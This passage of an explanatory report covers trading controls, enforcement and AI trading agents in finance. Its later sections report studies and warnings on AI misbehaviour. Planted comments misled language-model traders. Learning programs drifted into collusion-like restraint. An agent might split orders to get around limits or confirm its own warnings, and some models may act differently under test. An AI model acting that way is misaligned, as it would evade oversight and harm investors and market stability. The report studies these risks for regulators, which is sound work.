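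Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that trade against existing quotes. Suppose a market maker's cancellation arrives 30 microseconds after a sniper's order. If the exchange holds the sniper's order for three milliseconds, the cancellation takes effect 2,970 microseconds before that order can trade. The market maker could then run slower, more thorough checks on its own quotes, because a few microseconds would no longer decide whether it could withdraw them in time.

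The exchange cannot tell a sniper from a pension fund, so it delays both. When a fund buys on several exchanges at once, the market maker may see the first trades and withdraw its offer while the fund's order is waiting. Some of the quotes on the screen would then not be available. In 2020 the SEC rejected a four-millisecond delay of this kind at one of Cboe's exchanges.

American rules on routing have also restricted speed bumps. Rule 611 protects an exchange's quotes from being bypassed only if traders can reach them immediately, and the SEC has treated very short delays as meeting that requirement. If the SEC carries out its 2026 proposal to abolish the rule, exchanges might be freer to choose longer delays, but brokers would also face fewer restrictions on bypassing their quotes.

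A more radical change is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then matches them all at a single price. Orders that arrive in the same interval count as simultaneous, so a firm has to offer a better price to win. A delay matters only if it makes the firm miss the end of the interval. If signals arrive at random times, the chance of that is:

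chance of missing the auction = delay ÷ length of the interval

| What the firm does before it sends the order | Delay | Chance of missing a 100-millisecond auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks it in a programmable chip | 0.5 microseconds | 1 in 200,000 |
| Checks it in software | 5 microseconds | 1 in 20,000 |
| Asks a server 50 km away for the firm's total exposure | about 330 microseconds | 1 in 300 |
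| Has a person approve it | 5 seconds | certain |

If exchanges matched orders in periodic auctions, firms would have almost no reason to simplify their checks, and they would have time to add up their exposure across exchanges before each order. Human approval would still be far too slow, because auctions would have to be about eight minutes apart for a five-second decision to miss only one in a hundred.

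Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without latency arbitrage, such as batch auctions, would reduce investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. They get this figure by dividing what the races cost other traders, 0.53 basis points, by the average trading cost, just over 3 basis points. The estimate assumes that market makers would pass on all their savings. Evidence from the 2011 American ban supports that assumption, but the ban was a much smaller change than replacing continuous trading.

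Batch auctions also have drawbacks. An investor has to wait for the next auction and doesn't know the price beforehand, and prices at other exchanges may move before a market maker can hedge there. Some European venues already run short auctions alongside continuous trading, but an exchange that switched over completely could lose business to rivals that did not. It would also lose much of what it earns from selling fast connections. The firms that win most of the races also benefit from the current system, so a general move to batch auctions would probably happen only if a regulator required it.

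## Detecting and punishing breaches

Compulsory checks on orders do not stop firms from competing by cutting safety unless supervisors are likely to catch those that weaken their checks. Supervisors can tell little from an order alone, because a carefully checked order looks the same at the exchange as an unchecked one. They have to work from records, which they often start reading only after something has gone wrong.

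### Following an order back to its source

After an unexplained fall in a share price, an investigator can ask the exchange which members sold most. The investigator then traces one member's orders back, through any broker involved, to the algorithm that sent them and the person responsible for it. Tracing works only if each firm along the way recorded the order with a time and an identifier that match the other firms' records.

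In the EU, a venue's order records contain one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for execution. If a bank's trader decides to buy a share and leaves the timing to an algorithm, the first code identifies the trader and the second the algorithm. The codes help investigators find the algorithm but don't describe it, so investigators still need the firm's change log to learn which version was running. High-frequency firms must also keep their own time-ordered records of all orders, including cancellations, for five years.

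A badly assigned identifier can make it impossible to trace a trade to a particular person. Finance Magnates reported that FINRA criticised the American broker SpeedTrader for giving each customer account a single trader number, even when several people were authorised to trade through it. This made it harder for the firm to tell which of them was behind a suspicious trade.

An exchange's records also do not cover what happens inside a trading firm. They could show the flood of orders from Knight in 2012, but only Knight's own records could show that a technician had missed one of eight servers. The 711 warnings that Citigroup's trader saw in 2022 never reached an exchange.

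### How far the clocks may differ

An investigator who combines several firms' records needs to know how closely the firms' clocks agree. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) contains new EU rules on this, which have applied since 2 March 2026. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025) lists the regulation under its final number, 2025/1155.

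A high-frequency firm's clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time, the international standard, by at most 100 microseconds. The annex, in the copy held by the Council of the European Union, requires these firms to record times in steps of 0.1 microseconds or finer. The UK's table, as the FCA published it in January 2025, permits the same clock error but allows recording in steps of one microsecond.

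EU firms must also document the exact point in their systems where they apply the timestamp, and review the arrangement every year. One firm might stamp an order when the trading decision is made, and another when the order leaves the gateway. Without this record, an investigator could wrongly conclude that one firm was faster than the other.

In the United States, the SEC proposed in November 2026 letting most firms' clocks be off by up to 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the logs for three years. The table compares these tolerances with the London races of 2015.

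| Interval | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Most common winning margin in a race | 5 to 10 |
| Median winning margin | 46 |
| Permitted clock error for high-frequency trading in the EU | 100 |
| Largest permitted gap between two such clocks | 200 |
| Proposed clock error for most US firms | 50,000 |
| Permitted error for voice trading (EU) and proposed error for manual orders (US) | 1,000,000 |

EU rules allow two firms' clocks to differ by up to 200 microseconds, more than four times the median margin by which one firm beats another to a trade. The firms' own records therefore cannot show which of them acted first. Under the American proposal, the clocks could differ by about 2,000 times that margin.

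An exchange can usually tell which of two orders reached it first because it times both with the same clock. If that clock is 80 microseconds slow, it is slow for every order and the sequence is still right. Comparing orders sent to two exchanges is harder because each exchange uses its own clock. For example, a broker's own order might reach Frankfurt 50 microseconds before its client's order reaches Paris, according to the two exchanges' clocks. If each clock may be wrong by 100 microseconds, an investigator cannot tell from the times alone whether the broker traded ahead of its client.

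Less precise clocks are good enough for investigating most accidents. Knight's accident lasted about 45 minutes and produced roughly 1,500 trades a second, so a clock error of 50 milliseconds would leave the order of about 75 trades uncertain, but the loop would still be visible. Some traders want much more precise timing for their own reasons. In a notice the SEC (2026) published in March, an American exchange proposed selling a clock service because participants had asked for more precise synchronisation with its network.

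### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American regulators used to assemble market-wide records from many sources, which was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks orders in shares and options across all US exchanges and brokers. The exchanges and FINRA declared it fully implemented in July 2024.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the Consolidated Audit Trail recorded 154 trillion events in 2024 (about 611 billion per trading day), more than ten times the yearly number expected in 2016. The SEC had estimated a yearly running cost of about $55.8 million, but the original 2025 budget was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

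The industry fought over who should pay for the audit trail. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported that Citadel Securities and a trade group won a court ruling against the funding plan in July 2025. The court's main objection was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of each transaction evenly between the exchange and the brokers on the two sides.

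In March 2026 the SEC also approved shorter data retention and less processing for the database, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). It has let the operators remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth, after critics warned about surveillance and hacking. Investigators must now identify customers through another source, such as the older system for requesting data from brokers.

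On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail database and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026) reported in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that exchanges and brokers would still have to supply substantially the same information. The comment period runs until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule. Direct control would make one agency answerable for the costs, but Congress could then weaken market surveillance by cutting the budget, without changing any rule.

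The database does not cover ordinary futures. If the flash crash of May 2010 happened again, investigators would still have to combine the database's records with those of the futures markets to connect the selling of E-mini contracts with the collapse in share prices.

### The enforcement record

The table lists some of the best-known penalties for weak trading controls, with two recent ones at the end. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* describes the Velocity case, which concerns surveillance of completed trades rather than pre-trade limits. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes the TD Securities case.

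| Firm | What went wrong | Breach | Penalty | Firm's loss | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinium Capital | algorithms malfunctioned in futures markets | 2009 and 2010 | November 2011 | about $1m in one incident | $850,000 |
| Knight Capital | old code sent orders in a loop | August 2012 | October 2013 | over $460m | $12m |
| Goldman Sachs | system sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders | August 2013 | June 2015 | $38m | $7m |
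| Latour Trading | millions of orders broke rules on pricing and routing | 2010 to 2011 | September 2015 | none, it made money | about $8m |
| Merrill Lynch | limits too high to stop mistaken orders | 2012 to 2014 | September 2016 | not published | $12.5m |
| Citigroup | no hard block on the value of a basket | May 2022 | May 2024 | $48m | £61.6m |
| Velocity Clearing | inadequate supervision of trading alerts | from December 2019 | September 2025 | none reported | $1m |
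| TD Securities | limits too high, overrides not reviewed | November 2021 to April 2026 | 2026 | none reported | $85,000 |

Infinium and Latour, high-frequency firms trading their own money, account for two of the eight cases but only about 7% of the total paid, if Citigroup's fines are converted at roughly $78 million. Including Knight, which was both a fast market maker and a broker for other people's orders, raises the share to about 17%. Banks and other brokers paid the rest.

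This is a selection, and Citigroup alone accounts for about two thirds of the total, so the shares don't show which kind of firm breaks the rules more often. There seems to be no public count by type of firm. Fast firms may have better controls because they risk their own money on every order. Supervisors may also find their breaches harder to spot.

High-frequency trading firms have paid more for other offences. In 2014 the SEC fined Latour $16 million for holding too little capital, twice what the firm paid a year later in a case over its orders. In 2019 Tower Research, an affiliate of Latour, agreed to pay about $67 million because its traders had placed fake orders in futures markets.

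The TD Securities case is the most useful for judging whether penalties change behaviour. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* does not name the firm, but the exchange, fine and failures it describes match TD Securities'. One of the firm's limits allowed an order of up to 500% of a stock's average daily volume, or a week's trading. The firm later cut the limit to 30%.

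The firm's predecessor, Cowen, had settled with four exchanges and regulatory bodies in September 2023 over the same volume limit and the same failure to review traders' overrides. Cowen told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it did not fix them. The new fine was $85,000, or $225,000 including a related matter. FX News Group reported that neither company had a relevant disciplinary history, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier settlements that the exchange treated as an aggravating factor.

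### What deters a firm

A firm that thinks only about money will keep a weak control if:

yearly saving > added chance of an accident per year × (own loss + chance of a fine × fine)

Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by using a weak control, a figure within the range commenters gave the SEC for one firm's yearly spending on controls. The weak control adds a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and a regulator fines the firm after 80% of accidents. These percentages are invented, but the losses and fines below come from real cases.

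| Accident of the same size as | Expected loss per year | Expected fine per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | $9.2m | $0.19m | $9.4m |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $0.96m | $1.25m | $2.2m |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | $0.76m | $0.11m | $0.87m |

Knight's own loss makes up 98% of the deterrent in the first row, so the fine adds little. In the last row, the total is less than the $1 million saving, so the weak control is profitable. The fine would have to be over $15 million, rather than $7 million, to make it unprofitable. If an accident harmed only other people, the fine would have to exceed $62.5 million. No fine in the table against a high-frequency firm for weak controls is close to that amount.

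The risk of losing its own money is a poor deterrent for a small firm. A firm with $20 million of capital can lose no more than $20 million, and its clearing firm and other traders bear any loss beyond that. If the chance of such a loss is 2% a year, the firm's expected loss is at most $400,000 a year. A bankrupt firm may also never pay its fine.

The people who choose the control also have a shorter time horizon than the firm. If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, a manager who stays for five years has a 90% chance of leaving before one happens. The penalty then takes another year or two, or four in Latour's case. Every penalty in the enforcement table fell on a company. That is a good argument for personal accountability regimes such as the UK's, because a personal ban still applies after the manager leaves the firm.

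The calculation leaves out damage to reputation, lost clients and the cost of fixes a regulator demands. At a large bank, these could outweigh the fine, but they too mostly follow a public accident.

Supervisors can also fine firms for weak controls that have not yet caused an accident. If they have a 5% chance of catching a weak control each year, a fine of $20 million would cancel the $1 million saving. The $225,000 fine in the TD Securities matter would not cancel it even if they caught the firm every year. The firm's actual saving may have been much smaller, since changing a limit costs almost nothing, although reviewing overrides and handling more blocked orders takes staff. Spread over the four and a half years of the breach, the fine is about $50,000 a year, less than the $82,000 a year that the SEC once estimated an average broker would spend on complying with the Market Access Rule.

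### "Reasonably designed" and "effective"

The American rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and MiFID II requires "effective" controls that suit the firm's business. A broker with ten clients and a bank with thousands can both meet these standards, which do not go out of date when trading gets faster.

The drawback is that a firm cannot be certain beforehand whether a limit is good enough. A supervisor who challenges a limit before an accident has to argue about what might happen, and the firm can usually give a reason for its choice. After an accident the argument is much easier, perhaps too easy, because a limit that would have stopped the faulty order looks obvious in hindsight, even though the firm may have had good reasons to expect a different kind of error.

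Five of the eight penalties in the table followed trading accidents, including all those above $10 million. The other three show that regulators can act before an accident, but they need a benchmark for judging a firm's controls. Nasdaq Texas noted that TD Securities allowed prices 5% away from the market for shares above $50, while the exchange's own guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3%. In the Merrill Lynch case, the SEC pointed to a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Comparing a limit like this with the stock's daily volume is enough to show, without an accident, that it would stop almost nothing.

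Regulators could publish more numbers like this. For example, a firm might be allowed to set a limit above one day's average volume only if it justified the limit in writing. Many firms would then probably set their limits exactly at the published figure, even where a lower one would suit them better, but that would still be a large improvement on 500%.

### What a supervisor can verify

A limit's existence is the easiest thing to verify. A supervisor can ask the firm to send an oversized order in a test environment, or search the audit trail for orders that the limit should have stopped. If one reached an exchange, either the limit failed or someone released the order. A search that finds none is weak evidence that the limit works, because the firm may never have tried to send such an order.

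Checking whether limits are well set takes more work, but much of it is arithmetic. The imaginary firm from earlier allows orders of up to 10,000 shares, sends up to 100 messages a second and stops a strategy after 2,000 executions. For a share priced at €40, each limit looks sensible on its own, but together they would let a faulty algorithm buy €800 million of shares in 20 seconds unless a limit on total exposure stopped it first. A supervisor could calculate this from the firm's settings before anything went wrong.

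Many brokers apparently don't do such calculations. Besides the unreasonable and unexplained limits described earlier, FINRA's 2025 oversight report found brokers that relied on several separate controls without looking at the total. Some did not consider how long a market takes to attract new orders after a large trade uses up the waiting ones. Others had no record of which systems and limits their annual review had covered, so nobody could check whether it had missed any.

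FINRA's 2026 report repeats nearly all of these findings, often word for word. FINRA may have carried some of the text over, so the repetition is weak evidence that the faults are as common as before. But FINRA also widened several findings. In 2025 it criticised firms for letting alternative trading systems (private venues that compete with exchanges) set their limits for bonds, and in 2026 it extended the criticism to exchanges and to orders in general. The TD Securities case, with its loose volume limit and unreviewed overrides, closely matches the faults described in the reports.

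Staff attention is the hardest thing to verify. FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released an order after a soft block, and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. This makes it harder to release orders without thinking, though a trader can paste the same sentence every time. Timestamps are more revealing because they can show, for example, that an employee closed 300 alerts in ten minutes, an average of two seconds each.

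Brokers sometimes leave surveillance alerts unreviewed. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes one that left more than 10,000 unreviewed and at times relied on a single employee. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken that employee about five months of full-time work. The firm had surveillance software, so an inspector who only checked that it existed would have found nothing wrong.

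Airports test their security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Trading firms could similarly plant false alerts and record how many their staff follow up and how quickly. A regulator could then compare staff attention across firms using a measure that is hard to fake with paperwork. The alerts would have to stay inside the monitoring system, because a planted order that reached the market would itself be a trading accident.

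### Supervisors' staff and their use of AI

Detecting breaches takes people who understand trading systems, and trading firms can pay them far more than a government agency can. The SEC lost roughly a sixth of its staff in 2025. A review based on documents and meetings, like the FCA's in 2025, can show whether a firm has the right procedures but not how its code behaves. At Eurex, a rival firm rather than a supervisor made the dispute over message fragments public.

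American regulators stretch their resources by leaving much of the work to FINRA and the exchanges, as in the TD Securities case. Exchanges have the data and the technical staff, but the firms they discipline are also their customers, which may make the exchanges lenient. The small fine for a repeated breach is consistent with that, although small settlements are common at FINRA too.

Supervisors are turning to AI to review more material. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported on 4 December that agencies use it to monitor exposures and communications. AI could also compare a firm's self-assessment with its change log and settings, which would take an inspector days, and flag limits far above the firm's usual orders.

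Searching the order data itself is harder because of its volume. The American audit trail records 611 billion events a day, so a system that wrongly flagged one event in a billion would produce 611 false alerts a day. If an analyst can investigate four a day, the SEC would need about 150 analysts just to dismiss them. If AI did the first review and passed on only one alert in ten, the SEC would need about 15. It would then have to find out how many real breaches the AI had dismissed, for example by planting known cases among the alerts.

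## Trading systems that learn and AI agents

Most rules on automated trading assume that someone wrote the strategy and can explain it. With machine learning, a developer chooses the data, a goal and a training method, and the computer works out the strategy from them. An AI agent can also plan its own steps, such as reading the news, choosing which shares to buy and sending the orders. Many of the newest agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

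### A strategy that nobody wrote

If a programmer writes a rule to sell whenever a share falls 2% within a minute, a reviewer can read it, and the change log shows when someone raises the figure to 3%. A neural network has no line of code that states such a rule, because thousands or even billions of numbers jointly determine when it sells. After the firm retrains it on last month's prices, it may start selling at a fall of 1.5%, even though the code has not changed.

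A language model's behaviour can change without retraining, because its output depends on the wording of its instructions. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, ran trading experiments in which language models received good or bad news as coloured signals. The models performed well when green meant good news and red meant bad. With the colours swapped, they gave very few rational responses, although the signals carried the same information.

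ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting, and repeats for AI its warning that small changes can add up. Comparing the numbers inside two versions of a network reveals little, so the firm would have to compare their decisions. It could run both versions on the same 10,000 recorded market situations and count how often the new one decides differently from the last one it fully tested. If each week's retraining changes a random 1% of the decisions and none change back, about 41% will be different after a year.

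When a firm rents a language model, the supplier may update it. ESMA defines a material change broadly, so an update that may alter the algorithm's behaviour counts as one, even if the trading firm itself changed nothing. The firm therefore needs a contract that either fixes the version or gives the firm notice of updates and time to test them.

### What counts as an explanation

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically mentions AI. But firms must already have compliance staff who understand, at least in general terms, how their algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this duty that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It also wants supervisors to check how firms address AI in their annual self-assessments.

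ESMA does not define what counts as an adequate explanation. If a firm had to give the exact cause of every trade, it could hardly use a large neural network. If the standard were only a general understanding, staff could meet it by knowing what data the system uses, what objective it optimizes, how it behaved in tests and what its limits are.

The reason a language model gives for a trade may not be the real one. Suppose an agent sells bank shares and gives a rise in interest rates as the reason. Staff can rerun the decision without the news about rates, repeating it several times because the output varies from run to run. If the agent still sells just as often, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

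### Why the AI Act does not reach trading

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. ESMA says AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category, which the Act defines largely by a list of uses. In finance, these include judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance. Those decisions directly affect individuals, whereas a faulty trading algorithm mainly harms the firm and other traders.

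The EU reviews the list every year, so it could add trading later. That might not change human oversight much. The Act requires that the people in charge can monitor, override and stop the system, much as RTS 6 already does, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The formal assessment that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market would be a bigger change.

An AI system that deals directly with people can have a lighter duty of transparency. For example, a chatbot that helps private investors place orders may have to make clear that it is a machine.

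### How far trading firms use agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She based this on a review by an industry standards body but gave no figures, and she warned that the situation could change quickly.

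Other learning systems are further along. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have produced the best results. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports that this approach is already common in algorithmic trading. The SEC has also approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*).

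Large language models are far too slow for strategies that depend on being microseconds faster than competitors. They are better suited to choosing what to hold, while a conventional algorithm places the orders. A firm could therefore move a research agent into live trading just by connecting the agent's score directly to the size of the firm's orders. RTS 6 does not cover an agent whose notes a trader only reads, but under ESMA's interpretation it applies once the firm makes that connection.

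### "Unlikely to be realistic"

Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". The remark covered both shopping and trading. Letting agents act without human approval would be a real change in shopping, because people still approve most purchases. Trading regulators have never required a person to approve every order, but a trading agent might also take over the choice of strategy, which people have made until now.

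Breeden was concerned that trading agents might respond alike to the same event and make a crisis worse, especially if their goals drifted from the original ones. The Bank is using simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. Such guardrails would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

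The speech raised the guardrails as a question and proposed no rule. A market-wide switch to shut off one faulty model would be hard to build. An exchange can halt a share without knowing who is selling, but to stop every user of a particular model, it would need to know which firms use that model. EU order records identify the firm's algorithm but not the language model behind it. Stopping 50 firms at once would also remove their buy orders and could leave their positions unhedged.

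On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused UK regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how well senior managers need to understand the AI systems they oversee. Such guidance would help settle what counts as taking reasonable steps when a manager cannot understand a system's trading strategy.

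The Bank rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). It was already running scenario analysis and simulations, according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The June speech supports the Bank's claim to be active, but the Bank's research does not yet amount to the stress testing of firms that the committee wanted.

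On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The board's recommendations do not bind firms, so any effect would depend on national regulators.

### The American case for leaving the rules alone

The US Market Access Rule applies to an order whether a person, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent produced it. The SEC proposed rules on AI in 2023, mainly to address conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use it with investors, but withdrew them in June 2025. The CFTC's reasons for abandoning Regulation AT are also reasons not to write special rules for agents, since a detailed list of controls written in 2026 could soon be out of date.

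There is a good case for this approach. A limit of 10,000 shares per order stops an order for 600,000 whether a person or a program made the mistake. A rule for "AI agents" would have to define them, and firms could design systems that fall just outside the definition. But a limit on each firm's orders does little if many firms' agents make the same mistake at the same time with orders of ordinary size. Experiments can help show whether that is likely.

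### Whether language models follow the crowd

Hansen and Lee, Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own names, repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals in London, using four language models from 2024 and early 2025 instead of people. In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100. Traders take turns, and each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, it rises to 70, because the purchase suggests a good signal. A second trader with a bad signal should value the share at 50, since the two signals cancel out, and should therefore sell rather than copy the first trader.

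Across two versions of the experiment, the models acted on their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models based a trade on what others had done, regardless of their own signal, in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

In the second version, the price reacts more slowly to trades, and following other traders can be profitable. The models did this too rarely. When Hansen and Lee added advice on when following would be profitable, the models ignored their own signals more often but still tended not to herd. A trading firm would presumably give its agents such advice, so the first set of results may be too reassuring.

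Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied a different danger. They gave seven language models 64 market situations and asked how much each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each answer that simply responded to the gap between the share's price and its underlying value, and measured how closely the remainders matched. If the remainders vary by σ² and have an average correlation of ρ, then for N models:

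variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the remainder had a variance of 0.021 for one model, and averaging across more models could not reduce it below 0.010. Averaging ten independent models would reduce the variance to 0.0021, but with the correlation that Ross and colleagues found, it would fall only to about 0.011.

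More capable models resembled each other more. Capability, as measured by two general benchmarks, accounted for roughly half of the variation in correlation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from different suppliers might not make firms much more diverse. The evidence is limited, however. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and two models may match because both make sensible use of the same price trend.

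Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in one share, in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the share's underlying value as the number of models increased. Then the researchers gave every agent eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, sent only 42% of its orders in the right direction.

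The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they would follow planted instructions. Real news is seldom so unanimous, and the test had no human group for comparison. But the result is worrying for security as well as stability, because someone could plant false stories in sources that many agents read.

### Bubbles among different models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in another experiment that economists had first run with people. Six participants forecast a share's price over 50 rounds, and their forecasts determine it:

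price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the share is really worth. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. A bubble can therefore grow without any news, because optimistic forecasts raise the price almost to the level forecast.

Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. When all six participants used the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles. People had produced bubbles in five of six sessions. Three models forecast 60 or very close to it. The other seven models' forecasts were usually biased, but not aggressive enough to start a bubble.

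Six different models then traded together in one market, and about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, although only two of the models did so on their own. Some bubbles appeared after 25 calm rounds, so a quiet trial period would not have revealed the danger.

Even the models that had forecast 60 changed their behaviour when they were grouped with different models. When Saxena and colleagues put Gemini 3 Flash with five copies of a bubble-forming model, it soon began to forecast what the others would forecast. It earned 38% more than they did and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini also started to follow the trend in the same setup, but it slowed the bubbles down and earned less. A firm choosing between the two by profit would have chosen Gemini 3 Flash, even though it made the market less stable.

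The agents in this experiment made forecasts but placed no orders, and the market had no circuit breakers. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its instructions, so it may have recognised a published experiment.

### Learning not to compete

Dou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in a market where two traders know a share's true value. If both trade heavily on what they know, the price quickly reflects it and they earn less. They would earn more if both held back, but each could then gain by trading more than the other.

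Each trading program used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. The programs could not communicate with each other. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, and each continued until neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

In markets with little random trading, the two programs learned to hold back. If the price moved further than expected, which could mean that one of them had traded too much, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and then held back again. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, or roughly three quarters of the way from that level to the profits of a perfect cartel. When the programs could not see the previous price, both this pattern and the extra profit disappeared.

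In markets with a lot of random trading, profits were also too high, even without any threat of retaliation. A bold strategy sometimes made a large loss by bad luck, and the program then stopped using it, so both programs ended up trading too cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, and the programs had neither agreement nor intent. Competition law generally requires some kind of agreement, so the distinction matters for enforcement. It matters less to the investors on the other side of the trades, who lose money either way.

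A more serious doubt is whether real programs would ever learn this. Some sessions took billions of rounds, while real markets keep changing and new competitors can enter. Both traders also used the same algorithm and settings. The experiment shows that learning programs can arrive at such behaviour without instructions, but not how often they do.

### Where the experiments disagree

Hansen and Lee's results suggest that AI could make markets calmer, while Ross and colleagues' point to a new source of crashes. The difference probably has much to do with the information the agents had. In the first experiment, each agent had its own signal, so ignoring the crowd was usually sensible. In the second, every agent could see an estimate of the share's true value but also read the same false comments telling it not to trust that estimate, so the agents tended to make the same mistake together.

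The findings on diversity are harder to reconcile. Ross and colleagues worry that capable models are too similar and ask how to make them more varied. Saxena and colleagues found that a market of varied models was less predictable than most markets with only one model. A rule that made firms use different models could therefore reduce the risk from similar models but make the market less predictable.

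The type of AI also affects how agents behave. Anand and colleagues let AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Q-learning programs coordinated well, but when the fund's investment could default they withdrew too often, because a few bad losses outweighed many good results. Language models weighed the risk of default correctly, but when the best choice depended on what other investors would do, their beliefs about the others differed, which made the outcome hard to predict.

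In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building their own simulation to compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models. The project was still under way at its last update, on 4 June 2026, which gave no results. Because the simulation concerns which assets to hold, it will probably reveal more about herding over days or weeks than about accidents that last seconds.

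### The older safeguards against an agent

The table considers how each safeguard would work if an agent chose the trades.

| Safeguard | Works if nobody understands the strategy? | Weak point with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on orders | yes | the agent may learn to split its orders |
| Kill switch | yes, for stopping orders | nobody may know what the remaining positions are for |
| Circuit breaker | yes | agents may resume selling on the same false news |
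| Live monitoring | partly | staff can see a loss but may not find its cause |
| Soft blocks | no | the agent might confirm its own warnings |
| Testing and sign-off | partly | tests cover only a sample of possible behaviour |
| Order records | partly | investigators also need the agent's instructions and inputs |

Hard limits work best in a separate program that the agent cannot change. ESMA's advice to write them into the algorithm where possible does not suit a learned strategy, because an agent may not follow a limit written in its instructions. An agent rewarded for completing purchases may also learn to split a large order that would be blocked into small ones that pass, so the firm also needs a limit on the total across orders.

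A kill switch has to cut off every route by which the agent can trade, including other accounts and any programs it has started. Managing the positions the agent leaves open is harder. A trader who built a position can usually tell a colleague which futures hedge which shares, but if an agent built it, staff may have to work this out while prices are moving. The firm should therefore require the agent to record the purpose of each position when opening it.

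Circuit breakers don't depend on anyone's understanding, and they would give people time to correct false information. But in the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, a five-minute halt would achieve little if the agents read the same comments when trading resumed. These controls also wouldn't detect the behaviour that Dou and colleagues found. Those programs made money by trading less than competitors normally would, so they would rarely exceed a limit.

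Soft blocks depend on a person reading them, and an agent could dismiss hundreds of warnings faster than Citigroup's trader did. The firm should send an agent's soft warnings to an employee or turn them into hard blocks.

Testing still helps, but it is less informative about rare errors. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen test decisions, the firm can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.3%. At 5,000 decisions a day, that rate would still allow up to about 15 of them. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, in which case even a much larger test could mislead.

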